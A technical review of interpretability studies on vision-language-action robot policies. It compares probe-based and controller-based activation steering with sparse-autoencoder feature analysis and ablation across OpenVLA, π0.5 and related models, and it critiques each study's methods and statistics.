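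Action heads differ in how strongly they encourage linear representations. OpenVLA and π0-FAST score action tokens with a linear layer, as language models score words. This encourages a linear direction for each token's score, but OpenVLA's 256 bins for a movement could still lie on a curve rather than in order along one line. OpenVLA-OFT's nonlinear head doesn't encourage linear representations at all. Jeong and colleagues show that with such a head, moving along a probe's direction is no longer guaranteed to increase the probed quantity, so they had to calculate the head's effect separately. In π0.5, the action expert reads the backbone through attention, which encourages linear representations in the backbone to some extent, but it then refines its output over several nonlinear steps.

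Linear probes nevertheless work on all of these models. This doesn't refute Saurez and colleagues, because the linear structure could be left over from training the backbones to predict tokens. Each backbone learned to predict words through a linear output layer before its robot training, and the backbones of π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT also learned to predict action tokens. A cleaner test would compare policies trained from scratch on the same demonstrations, some with linear heads and some with nonlinear heads.

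### Adjusting the edit as the arm moves

Buurmeijer and colleagues' controller adjusts its edit according to the probe's reading, so nothing corrects an error in that reading. Babu and colleagues instead adjust their edit according to the arm's measured motion. Like earlier work, they edit neurons identified by the words those neurons promote, but they change the value at every step instead of keeping it constant.

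Their simpler version is a PID controller, a standard device in engineering. At each step it computes the error e, the difference between the target and the measured value, and sets the neurons to

α = 4.0 × e + 0.5 × (sum of errors so far) + 1.0 × (change in e)

It keeps α between 0 and 20. For height, the target is twice the arm's starting height, so an arm that starts at 0.5 m has a target of 1.0 m. If the arm has been at 0.6 m for ten steps, the error is 0.4 and its sum over those steps is 4, so α = 1.6 + 2.0 + 0 = 3.6. The edit weakens as the arm approaches the target.

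Whether the constant edit appears to work depends on the measure. On X-VLA, another vision-language-action model, fixing the neurons at 20 nearly quadrupled the summed height above the threshold, but the arm's average height fell slightly and the task success rate fell from 59% to 25%. The sum grows with time, so an arm that fails and hovers until the time limit can score higher than one that finishes quickly.

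A PID controller has no information about whether the task is going well, so Babu and colleagues also trained a second controller by reinforcement learning. It receives the current activations of ten selected neurons, their recent change, its own previous edit and the time elapsed, and it outputs a separate value for each neuron. Its reward combines the measured height or speed with a bonus for completing the task. Training started from the PID controller's edits. Without them, success in the speed tests was 1.5 to 9.5 percentage points lower in each of the four LIBERO suites.

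On OpenVLA in LIBERO, the learned controller restored the task success that had collapsed under the constant edit at 20, but it did not steer speed or height effectively. Average success was 73.9% when steering for height and 76.1% when steering for speed, slightly above the unedited policy's 71.4%. Average speed stayed within 0.3 cm/s of the unedited policy's in every suite, although the target was 30 cm/s. Average height never rose by more than 0.6 cm, and in LIBERO-Long it fell by 2.8 cm. The PID controller's results were similar. One possible reason is that Babu and colleagues looked for neurons related to all six directions of movement, including both "up" and "down", and the PID controller sets every selected neuron to the same value.

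Results were better on the BridgeData tasks, where the learned controller raised the average speed from 16.9 to 21.4 cm/s, about half the gain from the constant edit, and success rose from 40% to 48.9% instead of falling.

The gains in success are hard to attribute to steering alone, because Babu and colleagues trained a separate controller for each task in that task's own environment and rewarded it partly for completing the task. This amounts to further training on the test tasks, even though the policy's weights stay fixed. A controller trained the same way but rewarded only for completing the task would show how much of the improvement comes from this extra training.

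## Sparse features for general skills and for memorised demonstrations

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) could reveal skills that nobody thought to look for, but it needs many activations, which are scarce for robots. Khan, Boskov and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Controlling Vision–Language–Action Policies through Sparse Latent Directions* by using an existing SAE.

### An autoencoder borrowed from a language model

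Magma, the VLA that Khan and colleagues studied, contains the language model Llama 3. An SAE for layer 25 of Llama 3 was publicly available, so they inserted it at the same layer of Magma without training it on any robot data. They then collected pairs of inputs with similar scenes and prompts but opposite actions, such as opening and closing the gripper. For each of the N pairs, they computed the SAE's feature values z for both inputs and averaged the differences:

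v = (1/N) Σ (z_open − z_close)

They left out features that were rarely active and features that were often active for both actions. To steer, they added αv to the current feature values and decoded the result back into an activation.

In a simulated task of putting a carrot on a plate, the steered policy kept its gripper open for longer. Feature 4909 was one of the main contributors, and amplifying it clearly affected the gripper. But steering with that feature alone also changed the values of many others, so the edit was less precise than it would be if each feature could be changed separately.

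This is a small demonstration of one behaviour in one task. Khan and colleagues report no success rates, and the robot can't carry the carrot if its gripper stays open. Their edit also replaces the whole activation with the SAE's reconstruction, including its errors, and they don't say whether the unsteered baseline passed through the SAE too. The errors could be large, because the SAE was trained on Llama 3's activations on text, while Magma processes images and robot actions.

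### Features that follow a robot over time

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, trained SAEs on activations from two versions of π0.5, one fine-tuned on LIBERO and one on DROID, and from a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO. They ran recorded demonstrations through each network and stored the activations at several layers. They used 1,693 demonstrations from LIBERO and 2,000 from DROID for the π0.5 policies, and 428 from the LIBERO-Goal suite for OpenVLA.

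SAEs for language models usually treat each token as a separate example. A VLA processes hundreds of image tokens at every time step, and a single image patch carries little meaning. Swann and colleagues therefore averaged the activations of all tokens at a time step into one vector, so each feature has one value per time step. They also did this to save storage, because every token's activations for one layer would have taken about 3.5 terabytes for the DROID demonstrations.

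The SAE dictionaries are small. The one for the backbone of π0.5 has 2,048 features, equal to the dimension of the activations, and 100 are active at a time. The one for OpenVLA also has 2,048 features, half the dimension of its activations. Larger dictionaries had many more features that were never active, probably because there was too little data. But if the policy stores its concepts in superposition, a dictionary this small cannot give each concept its own feature.

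Swann and colleagues named features from curves of their values over time, shown next to the camera images. They counted a feature as interpretable if its rises and falls consistently matched an event or visual state that a person could identify, both within a demonstration and across several. For example, a feature that rises each time the gripper closes on an object would qualify.

They applied this test to 20 randomly chosen features from each of six SAEs and judged 95 of the 120 interpretable, or 79%. The share ranged from 70% to 90% across SAEs. Sampling error alone puts the overall figure within about seven percentage points either way. They also judged the features by eye and reported no check of whether a second person would agree. It would help to know how often random directions in activation space pass the same test, since many things in a robot demonstration rise and fall together.

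An interpretable feature may not be general. A feature that is active only while the robot opens one particular drawer in one scene is easy to name, but it would be little use to the policy in another kitchen.

### Four statistics and thirty labels

To tell the two kinds apart, Swann and colleagues computed four statistics for each feature, treating each demonstration as one episode:

- Onset count is the average number of times the feature switches on in an episode where it is active.
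- Episode coverage is the share of episodes in which it is active at all.
- Activation magnitude is its average value while active.
- Relative run length is the length of a typical active stretch as a share of the episode.

They expected a feature for a general skill, such as grasping, to be active in short bursts in many episodes. They expected a feature for a memorised demonstration to stay active through most of an episode, but only in a few similar episodes.

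They then labelled 30 features by hand for each dataset, 15 general and 15 memorised. Starting from a random episode, they looked for features with short bursts or with long, even activity. They searched the whole dataset for the moments that activated each candidate most and checked whether the pattern held in other episodes. They left out ambiguous features. Finally, they fitted a logistic regression to the labels. For LIBERO it gives

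P(general) = σ(−4.20 + 1.89 × onset count + 1.80 × coverage + 0.52 × magnitude − 0.36 × run length)

where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

An invented grasping feature switches on 2.5 times per episode, appears in 99% of episodes, has a magnitude of 1.0 and stays on for 10% of the episode. Its sum is −4.20 + 4.73 + 1.78 + 0.52 − 0.04 = 2.79, which gives a 0.94 probability that it is general. A second invented feature switches on once, appears in 2% of episodes, has the same magnitude and stays on for 80% of the episode. Its sum is −4.20 + 1.89 + 0.04 + 0.52 − 0.29 = −2.04, which gives a probability of 0.11.

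When Swann and colleagues held out each labelled feature in turn and fitted the classifier to the rest, it was right on all 30 features for LIBERO and on 96.7% for DROID. These scores are weak evidence of how well it handles the thousands of other features. The researchers left out ambiguous cases, which made the task easier. Their labelling rules also included coverage, onset count and magnitude, which are three of the classifier's four inputs, so to some extent the classifier was only recovering the rule behind its own labels.

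### How many features count as memorised

The classifier labelled nearly all features in all three policies as memorised:

| Policy and demonstrations | Layers combined | Active features | General | Memorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 4 backbone layers | 7,175 | 188 | 97.4% |
| π0.5, DROID | 4 backbone layers | 6,649 | 719 | 89.2% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 5 layers | 9,389 | 42 | 99.6% |

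In layer 5 of the LIBERO version of π0.5, only 32 of 2,044 active features were classified as general, yet Swann and colleagues judged 18 of the 20 they sampled from that layer interpretable. A random sample of 20 would include a general feature only about a quarter of the time, so almost all the features they found interpretable were classified as memorised.

Some of those labels are wrong, as Swann and colleagues acknowledge. Feature 1939 in the LIBERO model is active during the first 20 time steps of 73% of episodes, across scenes and tasks, and seems to represent the arm's starting pose. Because it switches on only once per episode, the formula gives it a probability of about 0.27 of being general. Feature 1381 in the DROID model is active when the robot grasps a lid, whether the lid is metal, glass, paper or plastic. It appears in 116 of the 135 episodes whose instructions contain the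 word "lid", but lids are rare in the dataset, so the classifier calls it memorised. The classifier measures how common a feature is and how often it switches on within an episode, and a general skill can score low on either measure.

The gap between LIBERO and DROID is also hard to interpret because each dataset has its own classifier. The DROID classifier gives much less weight to onset count (0.74) and more to coverage (2.36), with a constant of −1.78. If a feature switches on briefly and weakly once in every episode, with magnitude and run length close to zero, its probability of being general is 0.38 under the LIBERO formula and 0.79 under the DROID formula. It would therefore count as memorised in LIBERO and general in DROID. Swann and colleagues attribute the eight-point gap to DROID's greater variety, with 1,545 different instructions against 40 in their LIBERO data. That is plausible,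 but some of the gap may come from the change of classifier.

OpenVLA is a worse comparison. It differs from π0.5 in architecture as well as data, and Swann and colleagues applied the LIBERO classifier to it without fitting a new one. Their appendix is also inconsistent, naming a checkpoint fine-tuned on LIBERO-Spatial but describing the LIBERO-Goal demonstrations as matching its fine-tuning data. If the checkpoint's name is right, OpenVLA was not fine-tuned on these demonstrations, so its features are unlikely to be memories of them.

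A more basic question is whether the policy or the SAE memorised the demonstrations. The LIBERO data contain 1,693 demonstrations and the SAE has 2,048 features, enough for one per demonstration. Successive frames are nearly identical, so the SAE can easily reduce reconstruction error by learning a feature that fits one whole episode. Averaging over tokens probably adds to this effect, because most of the tokens come from images, and most of an image shows a background that doesn't change during the episode.

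Swann and colleagues trained seven SAEs from different random seeds to check whether the features depend on the SAE's starting weights. The strongest features for the episode they show reappeared across seeds. But every SAE learned from the same demonstrations, so features that memorise an episode would reappear too. They also trained an SAE on the activations of SigLIP, the image encoder of π0.5, before any robot training, and found much denser activity that didn't correspond to events. This suggests that the event-related features don't come directly from the image encoder. A stronger control would be to train the same SAE on the same backbone layer of a π0.5 model that had not yet been fine-tuned on LIBERO. If 97% of its features were also classified as memorised, the figure would reflect the method more than the policy.

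Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) used these statistics in *Beyond Task Success* to compare VLAs with world-action models, which are policies that also learn to predict how the scene will change. They added three measures, including how closely a feature's direction matches the network's later activations and how well its value predicts the robot's next actions. With these, they divided general features into reactive ones, which describe the present, and predictive ones, which carry information about what comes next. Models that generate future images before choosing an action had the clearest predictive features. All seven measures are correlational, so none shows that the policy uses a feature.

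### Longer fine-tuning and knowledge insulation

If fine-tuning on a small dataset makes a policy memorise, the features should become less general as training continues. Swann and colleagues looked for this in several π0.5 checkpoints from fine-tuning on DROID. With more training, average episode coverage fell and relative run length rose. The classifier uses both changes as signs of memorisation.

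The trends reversed under knowledge insulation, a training method that Driess and colleagues introduced in 2025. In ordinary fine-tuning, errors from the new action expert, which starts out untrained, also change the weights of the backbone and can damage what it learned earlier. Knowledge insulation stops these errors from reaching the backbone, which instead learns about robot control by predicting action tokens.

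The effects are small. For layer 5, the median probability of a feature being general was 0.190 after 10,000 training steps, 0.181 after 30,000, 0.179 after 60,000 and 0.181 after 90,000. With knowledge insulation it was 0.206. Swann and colleagues give these medians without error margins and say that the results only "weakly suggest" that the statistics track a policy's generality. They don't compare the medians with the policies' success on new tasks, which the statistics would have to predict to be useful during training.

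Knowledge insulation evidently doesn't prevent most features from being classed as memorised. Both released versions of π0.5 in the table above were trained with it, and 89% and 97% of their features still fell in that class.

An advantage of the statistics, if they work, is that computing them requires only recorded demonstrations, with no rollouts on a robot or in a simulator. Swann and colleagues present this on their project page as a main reason for the analysis, although they did not use the analysis to improve a policy.

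### Steering a pre-grasp feature and a transport feature

Some of the general features seem to correspond to steps in a manipulation task. In layer 5 of the LIBERO model, four of them are active in more than 99% of episodes. Feature 1129 switches on when the gripper grasps or places an object, so it switches on twice in a task with one object and four times in a task with two. Feature 128 becomes more active as the gripper moves into position above the object, before the grasp. Feature 1902 is active while the arm carries the object, and becomes more active as the object nears its destination. Feature 445 is active mainly near the end of the task.

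The DROID model has similar features. One activates at transitions between stages of a task, and does so 16 times in an episode where the robot moves eight bottles. Another activates during pinch grasps of thin objects, such as plate edges and sugar packets, and about half as strongly during wider grasps.

These descriptions are based on when the features are active, and a feature that tracks grasping could reflect the robot's measured state, which π0.5 receives as an input. Swann and colleagues therefore steered the policy with two of the features. They added a feature's decoder direction at every token position, from the tenth time step to the end of the rollout. Unlike the edit to Magma, this leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

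With feature 128, in all three tasks described, the arm moved to the correct object, hovered above it and didn't pick it up. The tasks involved a bowl in a drawer, a moka pot and a can of soup. With feature 1902, also in three tasks, the arm skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination. In the soup task it ran into the basket and pushed it aside.

Both results fit the idea that the features represent stages of the task. When the signal for "aligning above the object" stays on, the policy never moves on to the grasp. When the signal for "carrying" is on from the start, the policy behaves as if it already held the object. On this interpretation, the edit changes the network's estimate of how far the task has progressed. Feature 1902 contrasts with the height probe of Jeong and colleagues, where adding the probe's direction could push the robot the opposite way. If feature 1902 represented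 only closeness to the destination, adding it might have made the arm stop early.

The evidence for feature 1902 is stronger than the evidence for feature 128. Skipping the grasp and continuing to the right destination is a specific change that random interference is unlikely to produce. Hovering is a more common failure, and the edits that Babu and colleagues tested on other VLAs also left arms hovering until time ran out. Swann and colleagues steered with random SAE features, but they report only how far those edits moved the arm, not how often they caused hovering.

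Steering two features in three tasks each is also a narrow test. Swann and colleagues give no success rates or number of rollouts, and they picked the features because their activity was easy to interpret. They also steered with memorised features, some of which pushed the arm in a particular direction, while others seemed to make it repeat a memorised movement. If a memorised feature reliably reproduced the movement from its own demonstration, that would be good evidence that the policy itself had memorised something, but they show only selected videos.

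### Clean features that steer poorly

Swann and colleagues found that many features with a clear pattern of activity had weak or unpredictable effects when used for steering. They suggest that the rest of the network may transform the edit nonlinearly before it reaches the actions, or that the feature may predict an event without helping to cause it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* came to a similar conclusion about probes for the Sokoban agent's moves.

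The problem also occurs outside robotics. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that correlation with a behaviour, a common criterion for choosing steering features, is not the best one. Features whose directions are similar to a probe's tend to steer about equally well, so a ranking by correlation can leave out useful ones. An SAE can also split one concept between several features, so steering with any one of them may have little effect.

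The effect of steering also depends on the layer. Swann and colleagues steered with ten random features at each of eight layers of π0.5 and measured how far the gripper moved from its usual path. Steering at the first layer of the action expert had the largest effect, and the effect fell sharply in later layers. Backbone layers had less effect than expert layers at the same depth, and the last backbone layer had none, as expected, because the expert doesn't read its output. Both of the steered features are in layer 5 of the backbone, where edits have a modest effect. That could explain why some clean features did nothing, and a stronger edit or an earlier layer might have revealed an effect.

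Averaging over tokens limits what these features can control. Applying the same edit at every token position suits a feature like "carrying", but it works poorly for directing the arm to one object among several, as with the colour neurons that Jin and colleagues tested. Averaging can also discard information the policy needs, though Grant and colleagues found that the damage depends on the architecture.

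Swann and colleagues tried a finer version, with one vector for each camera image and one for each word of the instruction. One feature was active on the nouns in the instruction but not on the verbs or the images. Most of the others were harder to interpret than the averaged features. Fewer than ten per layer seemed general, and these were often most active on "the" or "and". The researchers think more training data would help.

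The March 2026 version of the paper reports steering only in simulation. Grant and colleagues cite the work as a later conference paper and describe a test on a real DROID arm, in which steering with SAE features of π0.5 changed which object the robot chose when the instruction was empty. An empty instruction makes steering easier because the edit doesn't have to overcome a competing command.

Grant and colleagues also object that steering single features cannot show whether a policy recognises an object or has learned where it usually stands, because the object and its position always vary together in the training data. This objection applies to feature 1902. The arm went to the plate in two tasks and to the basket in the third, so the feature doesn't encode one fixed destination. But each plate and basket was presumably in its usual LIBERO position, so the policy could have reached it from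 memory of the scene. Moving the basket and steering with the same feature would show whether the arm goes to the basket's new position.

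## Switching sparse features off in two kinds of robot policy

Swann and colleagues labelled features by hand and by eye, and considered the arm's behaviour only when interpreting a feature. Jin and colleagues instead use the arm's motion to find the important moments of a task, then look for SAE features that change at those moments. They switch these features off in closed loop to see whether the policy still works. They tested the token-based OpenVLA and the flow-matching π0.5 on four LIBERO suites.

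### Events from the arm's path

The researchers recorded 50 rollouts per task, then used Automatic Waypoint Extraction to reduce each gripper path to a few keyframes. These are the smallest set of points for which straight lines between them stay within a fixed distance of the real path at every time step. If the gripper moves 30 cm sideways and then 10 cm down, a straight line from start to finish misses the corner by more than 9 cm, so with a limit of 5 cm the corner becomes a keyframe. The LIBERO rollouts had about four to seven keyframes each.

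Jin and colleagues then grouped keyframes that show the same event in different rollouts of a task. Comparing positions alone could confuse a grasp with a nearby release, so they compared five camera frames around each keyframe, the robot's state, and how far the rollout had progressed, giving the images the most weight. They kept the groups that recurred in at least half of a task's rollouts, 173 of 230 for OpenVLA and 172 of 200 for π0.5. A vision-language model wrote a short label for each OpenVLA group, but the labels don't affect the ranking of features.

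The events don't depend on the SAE, so they provide independent evidence when a feature matches one. However, anything that doesn't show up in the arm's path, such as recognising which object the instruction names, can't produce an event of its own.

### Ranking features by how they change

Jin and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each layer and suite on single-token activations, with 64 features active on average. They then scored each feature at each event over a window from five steps before the keyframe to five steps after it. They subtracted the feature's average over the window, compared the remainder with three shapes (a brief pulse, a step up and a step down), and used the best match as the score.

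For example, in a shorter window of five steps, one feature might have the values 0, 0, 2, 2, 2 around a grasp while another stays at 5. The first scores about 2.2 on the step-up shape, and the second scores 0 because nothing is left after subtracting its average. A ranking by average activity would put the second feature first.

The researchers used two such rankings for comparison, one by average activity near events and one by average activity over the whole task. They also drew features at random from those that were active at least once and had not been selected by any other ranking.

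To test a feature, they multiply its value by α, which gives an edited list z′, and change the activation x only by the difference between the two reconstructions:

x′ = x + Dz′ − Dz

This is equivalent to the edit that Stevens and colleagues used on vision models, which adds the reconstruction error back. Setting α = 0 switches the feature off, and α = 1 changes nothing. The size of the edit depends on how active the feature is at each step. If its value is 3, switching it off subtracts three times its direction, and if its value is 0, the edit does nothing. The fixed vectors that Swann and colleagues added have the same size at every step. Scaling therefore disturbs the policy less, but it can strengthen a feature only if that feature is already active.

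### Success under reconstruction

An SAE that loses information the policy needs is a poor guide to how the policy works. To check for this loss, Jin and colleagues replaced the whole activation at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and ran the policy for ten rollouts per task. The table gives averages over the four suites.

| Part of the policy | Layer | Variance explained | Features ever active | Success, unedited | Success with reconstruction |
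|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0 | 91.1% | 94.1% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA | 16 | 99.9% | 3.1% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA | 24 | 99.8% | 3.4% | 68.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenVLA | 31 | 99.5% | 8.0% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 backbone | 0, 5, 11, 16 | 96.3–99.6% | 99.9–100% | 96.8% | 95.8–97.8% |
| π0.5 action expert | 0, 5, 11, 17 | 95.9–99.7% | 14.8–96.7% | 96.4% | 95.8–97.2% |

The SAE at layer 16 of OpenVLA explains 99.9% of the variance, the usual offline measure, yet the robot never completes a task when the policy runs on the SAE's reconstruction. One possible cause is that reconstruction error depends mostly on large components, even when a small one determines the action. Tan and colleagues tried to correct this weakness in the SAE for their game agent.

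The number of features in use doesn't predict success either. Success barely changes at layer 5 of π0.5's expert with only about 150 features in use, so the low count at layer 16 of OpenVLA, where only about 1,000 of the 32,768 features are ever active, doesn't by itself show that the reconstruction there is too crude.

The OpenVLA result does not depend on a single SAE training run. With three SAEs trained on layer 31 from different random seeds, the policy's success rate on LIBERO-Goal averaged 32%, compared with 76% for the unedited policy. With three SAEs for the last layer of π0.5's expert, the average was 98%, the same as for the unedited policy.

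*Beyond Reconstruction Error* (2026) finds a similar mismatch in the methods these models use to compress movements into action tokens. A discrete cosine transform reconstructed the movements less accurately than principal component analysis, yet the policy trained on it succeeded 3 percentage points more often. A learned autoencoder had the lowest reconstruction error but not the highest success rate.

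### Why action tokens magnify small errors

OpenVLA chooses each of an action's seven values from 256 bins, taking the bin with the highest score. Suppose bin 166, a movement of about 0.30, scores 4.0, and bin 128, almost no movement, scores 3.9. If the reconstruction error lowers the first score by 0.15, OpenVLA picks bin 128 and the arm barely moves. A network that outputs the movement as a number might give 0.29 instead of 0.30 after the same error.

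The risk grows with the number of choices. If an error leaves each choice unchanged 95% of the time, independently of the others, all seven choices in an action stay the same only 70% of the time. Even at 99% per choice, the chance that 100 actions in a row (700 choices) are all unchanged is below 0.1%. Most of these changes may be harmless, because moving to the neighbouring bin in *OpenVLA* shifts the target by only 0.4% of the range. But OpenVLA predicts each token from the ones before it, so a wrong choice for the first dimension can alter the other six.

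Closed-loop control can then make the failure permanent. Jin and colleagues observed that failed OpenVLA rollouts usually fell to near-zero actions and stayed there. If the arm doesn't move, the next camera image is almost the same as the last one, and the policy outputs the same actions again. They attribute the partial success at layer 31 to there being few later layers to amplify the error.

Grant and colleagues reached the same explanation independently. Their SAEs for OpenVLA explained 87% to 96% of the variance, but the policy failed every task when an SAE was inserted at any layer but the last. They report 99.2% success with an SAE in OpenVLA-OFT, which has the same Llama 2 backbone but outputs continuous movements. This is a closer comparison than OpenVLA against π0.5, which differ in almost every respect. It still doesn't isolate the effect of discrete action tokens, because OpenVLA-OFT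 also predicts eight steps in a single pass, so no prediction depends on an earlier one.

Policies that output continuous actions can still fail when SAE reconstructions replace their activations. Grant and colleagues also ran this test on five such policies, including SmolVLA, a 450-million-parameter model, and GR00T N1.5, which was developed for humanoid robots. They tried SAEs that reconstruct each token separately and SAEs that reconstruct the average over tokens and copy it to every position. The success rates below, in percent, are averages over layers.

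| Policy | Unedited | SAE on each token | SAE on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (expert) | 89.9 | 81.3 | 3.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4 | 80.1 | 7.3 |
| X-VLA | 95.2 | 50.6 | 80.4 |
| SmolVLA (expert) | 67.3 | 67.2 | 66.4 |
| GR00T N1.5 (action network) | 83.9 | 80.0 | 82.6 |

X-VLA lost almost half its success with token-by-token SAEs, although their reconstruction error was about a ninth of the error for OpenVLA-OFT. OpenVLA-OFT's average of 80.1% is also well below the 99.2% that the same paper cites as evidence for the token explanation. The tokens probably explain much of OpenVLA's collapse, but other properties of a network evidently matter too.

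Averaging breaks π0.5 because its expert has 50 positions, one for each future step in the chunk, and an averaged reconstruction gives all of them the same vector. The network can't distinguish the step that approaches the object from the step that grasps it. On OpenVLA-OFT, the collapse under averaging disappeared when Grant and colleagues added the reconstruction to the original activation as a correction instead of replacing the activation.

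Grant and colleagues found that SAEs lowered π0.5's performance by 8.6 points, while Jin and colleagues found almost no loss. Part of the difference may come from the choice of layers. Grant and colleagues' figure covers all 18 layers of the expert, and their success rate on LIBERO-Object ranged from 55% to 100% depending on the layer. Jin and colleagues' figure covers four layers.

### Switching off one feature at a time

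For each ranking, Jin and colleagues took the top five features for OpenVLA and the top three for π0.5, and set each to zero in separate rollouts. On OpenVLA they used only layer 31, the one layer where the policy still worked when it ran on reconstructed activations. The table shows average success rates in percent.

| Part of the policy | Layer | Unedited | Event ranking | Active near events | Active over the task | Random features |
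|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 31 | 68.0 | 48.8 | 63.8 | 63.5 | 68.7 |
| π0.5 backbone | 0, 5, 11, 16 | 96.8 | 94.2–96.0 | 94.7–96.7 | 94.0–96.7 | 95.8–96.3 |
| π0.5 action expert | 0 | 96.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95.7 |
| π0.5 action expert | 5 | 96.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 73.0 |
| π0.5 action expert | 11 | 96.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 88.3 |
| π0.5 action expert | 17 | 96.4 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 89.3 |

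On OpenVLA, switching off a feature from the event ranking lowered performance by 19.2 points on average, while switching off random features raised it by 0.7. (An earlier version of the paper measured the same results against a baseline of 70.0%, which gives −21.2 and −1.3.) The top three features caused nearly all of the loss. Switching off features with high average activity lowered performance by only 4 to 5 points, so the event ranking captures something that average activity doesn't. The two methods' selections overlapped by only 5%.

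Switching off a single feature in the π0.5 backbone did little. Jin and colleagues suggest that attention dilutes the edit by mixing each backbone position with many others. Switching off 16 random backbone features at once did more damage, mostly at the first layer, where success on LIBERO-Goal fell from 97.8% to 8.0%. The same edit reduced success to 79.3% at layer 5 and 96.0% at layer 16. The ten LIBERO-Goal tasks differ only in their instructions, and in the videos the robot often carried out a different task competently. The first layer therefore seems to carry the instruction, spread over enough features that removing one has little effect.

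In the action expert, switching off almost any highly active feature stopped the robot completing tasks, and at layers 5, 11 and 17 switching off even random features lowered task success by 7 to 23 points. The effects were too strong for the experiment to distinguish between the feature rankings, so it doesn't show that event-ranked features in the expert are special.

Grant and colleagues saw the same sensitivity in their own SAEs. In most layers of π0.5's expert and of GR00T's action network, removing a single feature cut the success rate by 50 percentage points or more for at least 40% of the features tested. In almost every layer of OpenVLA-OFT, X-VLA and SmolVLA, fewer than 10% of removals had that large an effect, and model size doesn't explain the difference.

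SmolVLA's apparent robustness may be partly due to where the features were switched off. Grant and colleagues could edit only the output of the feed-forward part of each layer, which left the rest of the residual stream unchanged. Jin and colleagues compared edits to the feed-forward output and the residual stream at layer 31 of OpenVLA on LIBERO-Spatial, where the unedited policy succeeded 80% of the time. Switching off the top features lowered success to 51.6% in the residual stream but only to 75.2% in the feed-forward output. Replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction also did less harm in the feed-forward output, with 83% success against 67%. The feed-forward output therefore tolerates an SAE better, but switching off features there reveals less about how they affect behaviour.

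### Sparse features against simpler directions

A more active feature gets a larger edit, so a fair comparison needs edits of equal size. Jin and colleagues reduced the selected feature to 0.6 of its value, measured how far this moved the activation, and then moved the activation the same distance along directions that don't require an SAE.

At the last layer of π0.5's expert, the unedited policy succeeded in 99.0% of rollouts. Switching off the SAE feature lowered this to 77.0%, compared with 79.5% for a principal component (a direction of large variance), 83.0% for a single coordinate of the activation, and 89.0% for a random direction. The error margins of the SAE feature and the principal component overlap. Training an SAE takes far more compute than principal component analysis, but here the SAE feature was barely more disruptive, if at all.

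None of the edits measurably affected OpenVLA, whose success rate stayed between 70.5% and 73.0%. Reducing features to 0.6 is apparently too mild for layer 31, so the clear result for the event ranking depends on removing them completely.

The choice of features also depends on the SAE. At most two of the top five features matched between SAEs trained from different seeds. The effect of switching features off varied less. Switching off event-ranked features from three separately trained SAEs lowered π0.5's success on LIBERO-Goal by 67 to 89 points.

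### Edit strength and the height of a bowl

Partial edits might show finer effects than full removal. Jin and colleagues varied α between 0 and 1 in π0.5's expert on LIBERO-Long. Success rose steadily from collapse to normal at every layer they tried, but most of the rise occurred within a narrow range of α, so the edit's effect was closer to all-or-nothing than gradual.

They also amplified features while the robot lifted a bowl. For two features, this raised the bowl 6.1 cm and 7.2 cm higher than in unedited rollouts. One of the two was randomly sampled, so the extra height is no evidence that the event ranking finds features for lifting. Stronger activity in many parts of the expert may simply make movements larger.

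A later test, with different SAEs and 30 new starting states per setting, gave a smaller but better controlled result. The table shows how scaling feature 21, at layer 5 of the expert, affected the task "put the bowl on the stove".

| Scale | Change in maximum bowl height | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −14.1 cm | 0 of 30 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 cm | 29 of 30 |
| 1 (unedited) | 0 | 30 of 30 |
| 1.5 | +0.9 cm | 29 of 30 |
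| 2 | +0.6 cm | 30 of 30 |

Halving the feature had little effect, but removing it prevented the robot from completing the task. Amplifying it by a factor of 1.5 raised the bowl 2.2 cm higher than amplifying a random feature by the same factor, so this effect seems specific to the feature. Amplifying a second feature raised a carton of milk no higher than amplifying a random feature did.

The researchers then replaced the instruction with one unrelated to moving objects. The unedited policy still put the bowl on the stove in 9 of 30 rollouts, and amplifying feature 21 did not make it lift the bowl higher. The feature may adjust a lift the policy has already selected, but it doesn't start one.

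### What a success rate leaves out

Most of these experiments record only whether the robot completed the task, and very different changes in behaviour can give the same success rate. Jin and colleagues measured how far OpenVLA's gripper strayed from its unedited path on LIBERO-Spatial. Removing event-ranked features moved it 5.4 cm further from that path than removing random ones. Even when both the edited and the unedited rollout succeeded, which a success rate would count as no change, the path shifted by 4.5 cm on average for event-ranked features and 1.8 cm for random ones.

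A low success rate after removing a feature also doesn't show what the feature does. For each of 118 events in OpenVLA, the researchers removed the best-matching feature once on the event's own task and once on another task from the same suite. Success was 64.1% on the event's own task and 63.1% on the other. If the features were specific to their events, success should have fallen less on the other task. These features probably contribute to movements that many tasks share, such as reaching and grasping.

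The effect of an edit also depends on its timing. In 12 tasks where the unedited π0.5 had succeeded, removing one event-ranked feature throughout the rollout reduced the success rate to 16.7%. Removing it only for the last 30 steps before the task would normally finish left a success rate of 71.1%, and removing it only for an earlier 30 steps, chosen because the feature was most active then, left 58.3%. Errors presumably compound over a rollout, so the result of removing a feature throughout may depend as much on how well the policy recovers as on what the feature does.

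### Approaching chips with a real arm

Jin and colleagues also tested SAE features on the robot and chip task where Häon and colleagues got noisy results from steering neurons. Every instruction named a colour, and Jin and colleagues swapped the positions of the two piles between rollouts so that the arm couldn't succeed by repeating one movement. They weakened features at three layers of the action expert and measured how far the gripper ended from the chips named in the instruction.

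Weakening features at layer 17 had the clearest effect, and the distance grew with the strength of the edit. Results at the two earlier layers were noisier. A larger distance means only that the arm followed the instruction less accurately. Many kinds of damage could cause that, so it doesn't show that the features represent colour.

They kept the edits mild because strong ones can produce large, sudden movements that endanger the robot and the people near it. In simulation, removing one feature from π0.5's expert made the arm unstable until time ran out on a task it normally finished in 97 steps. In OpenVLA, adding a fixed vector about one and a half times as long as the activation drove the arm far from the task, where it locked into position.

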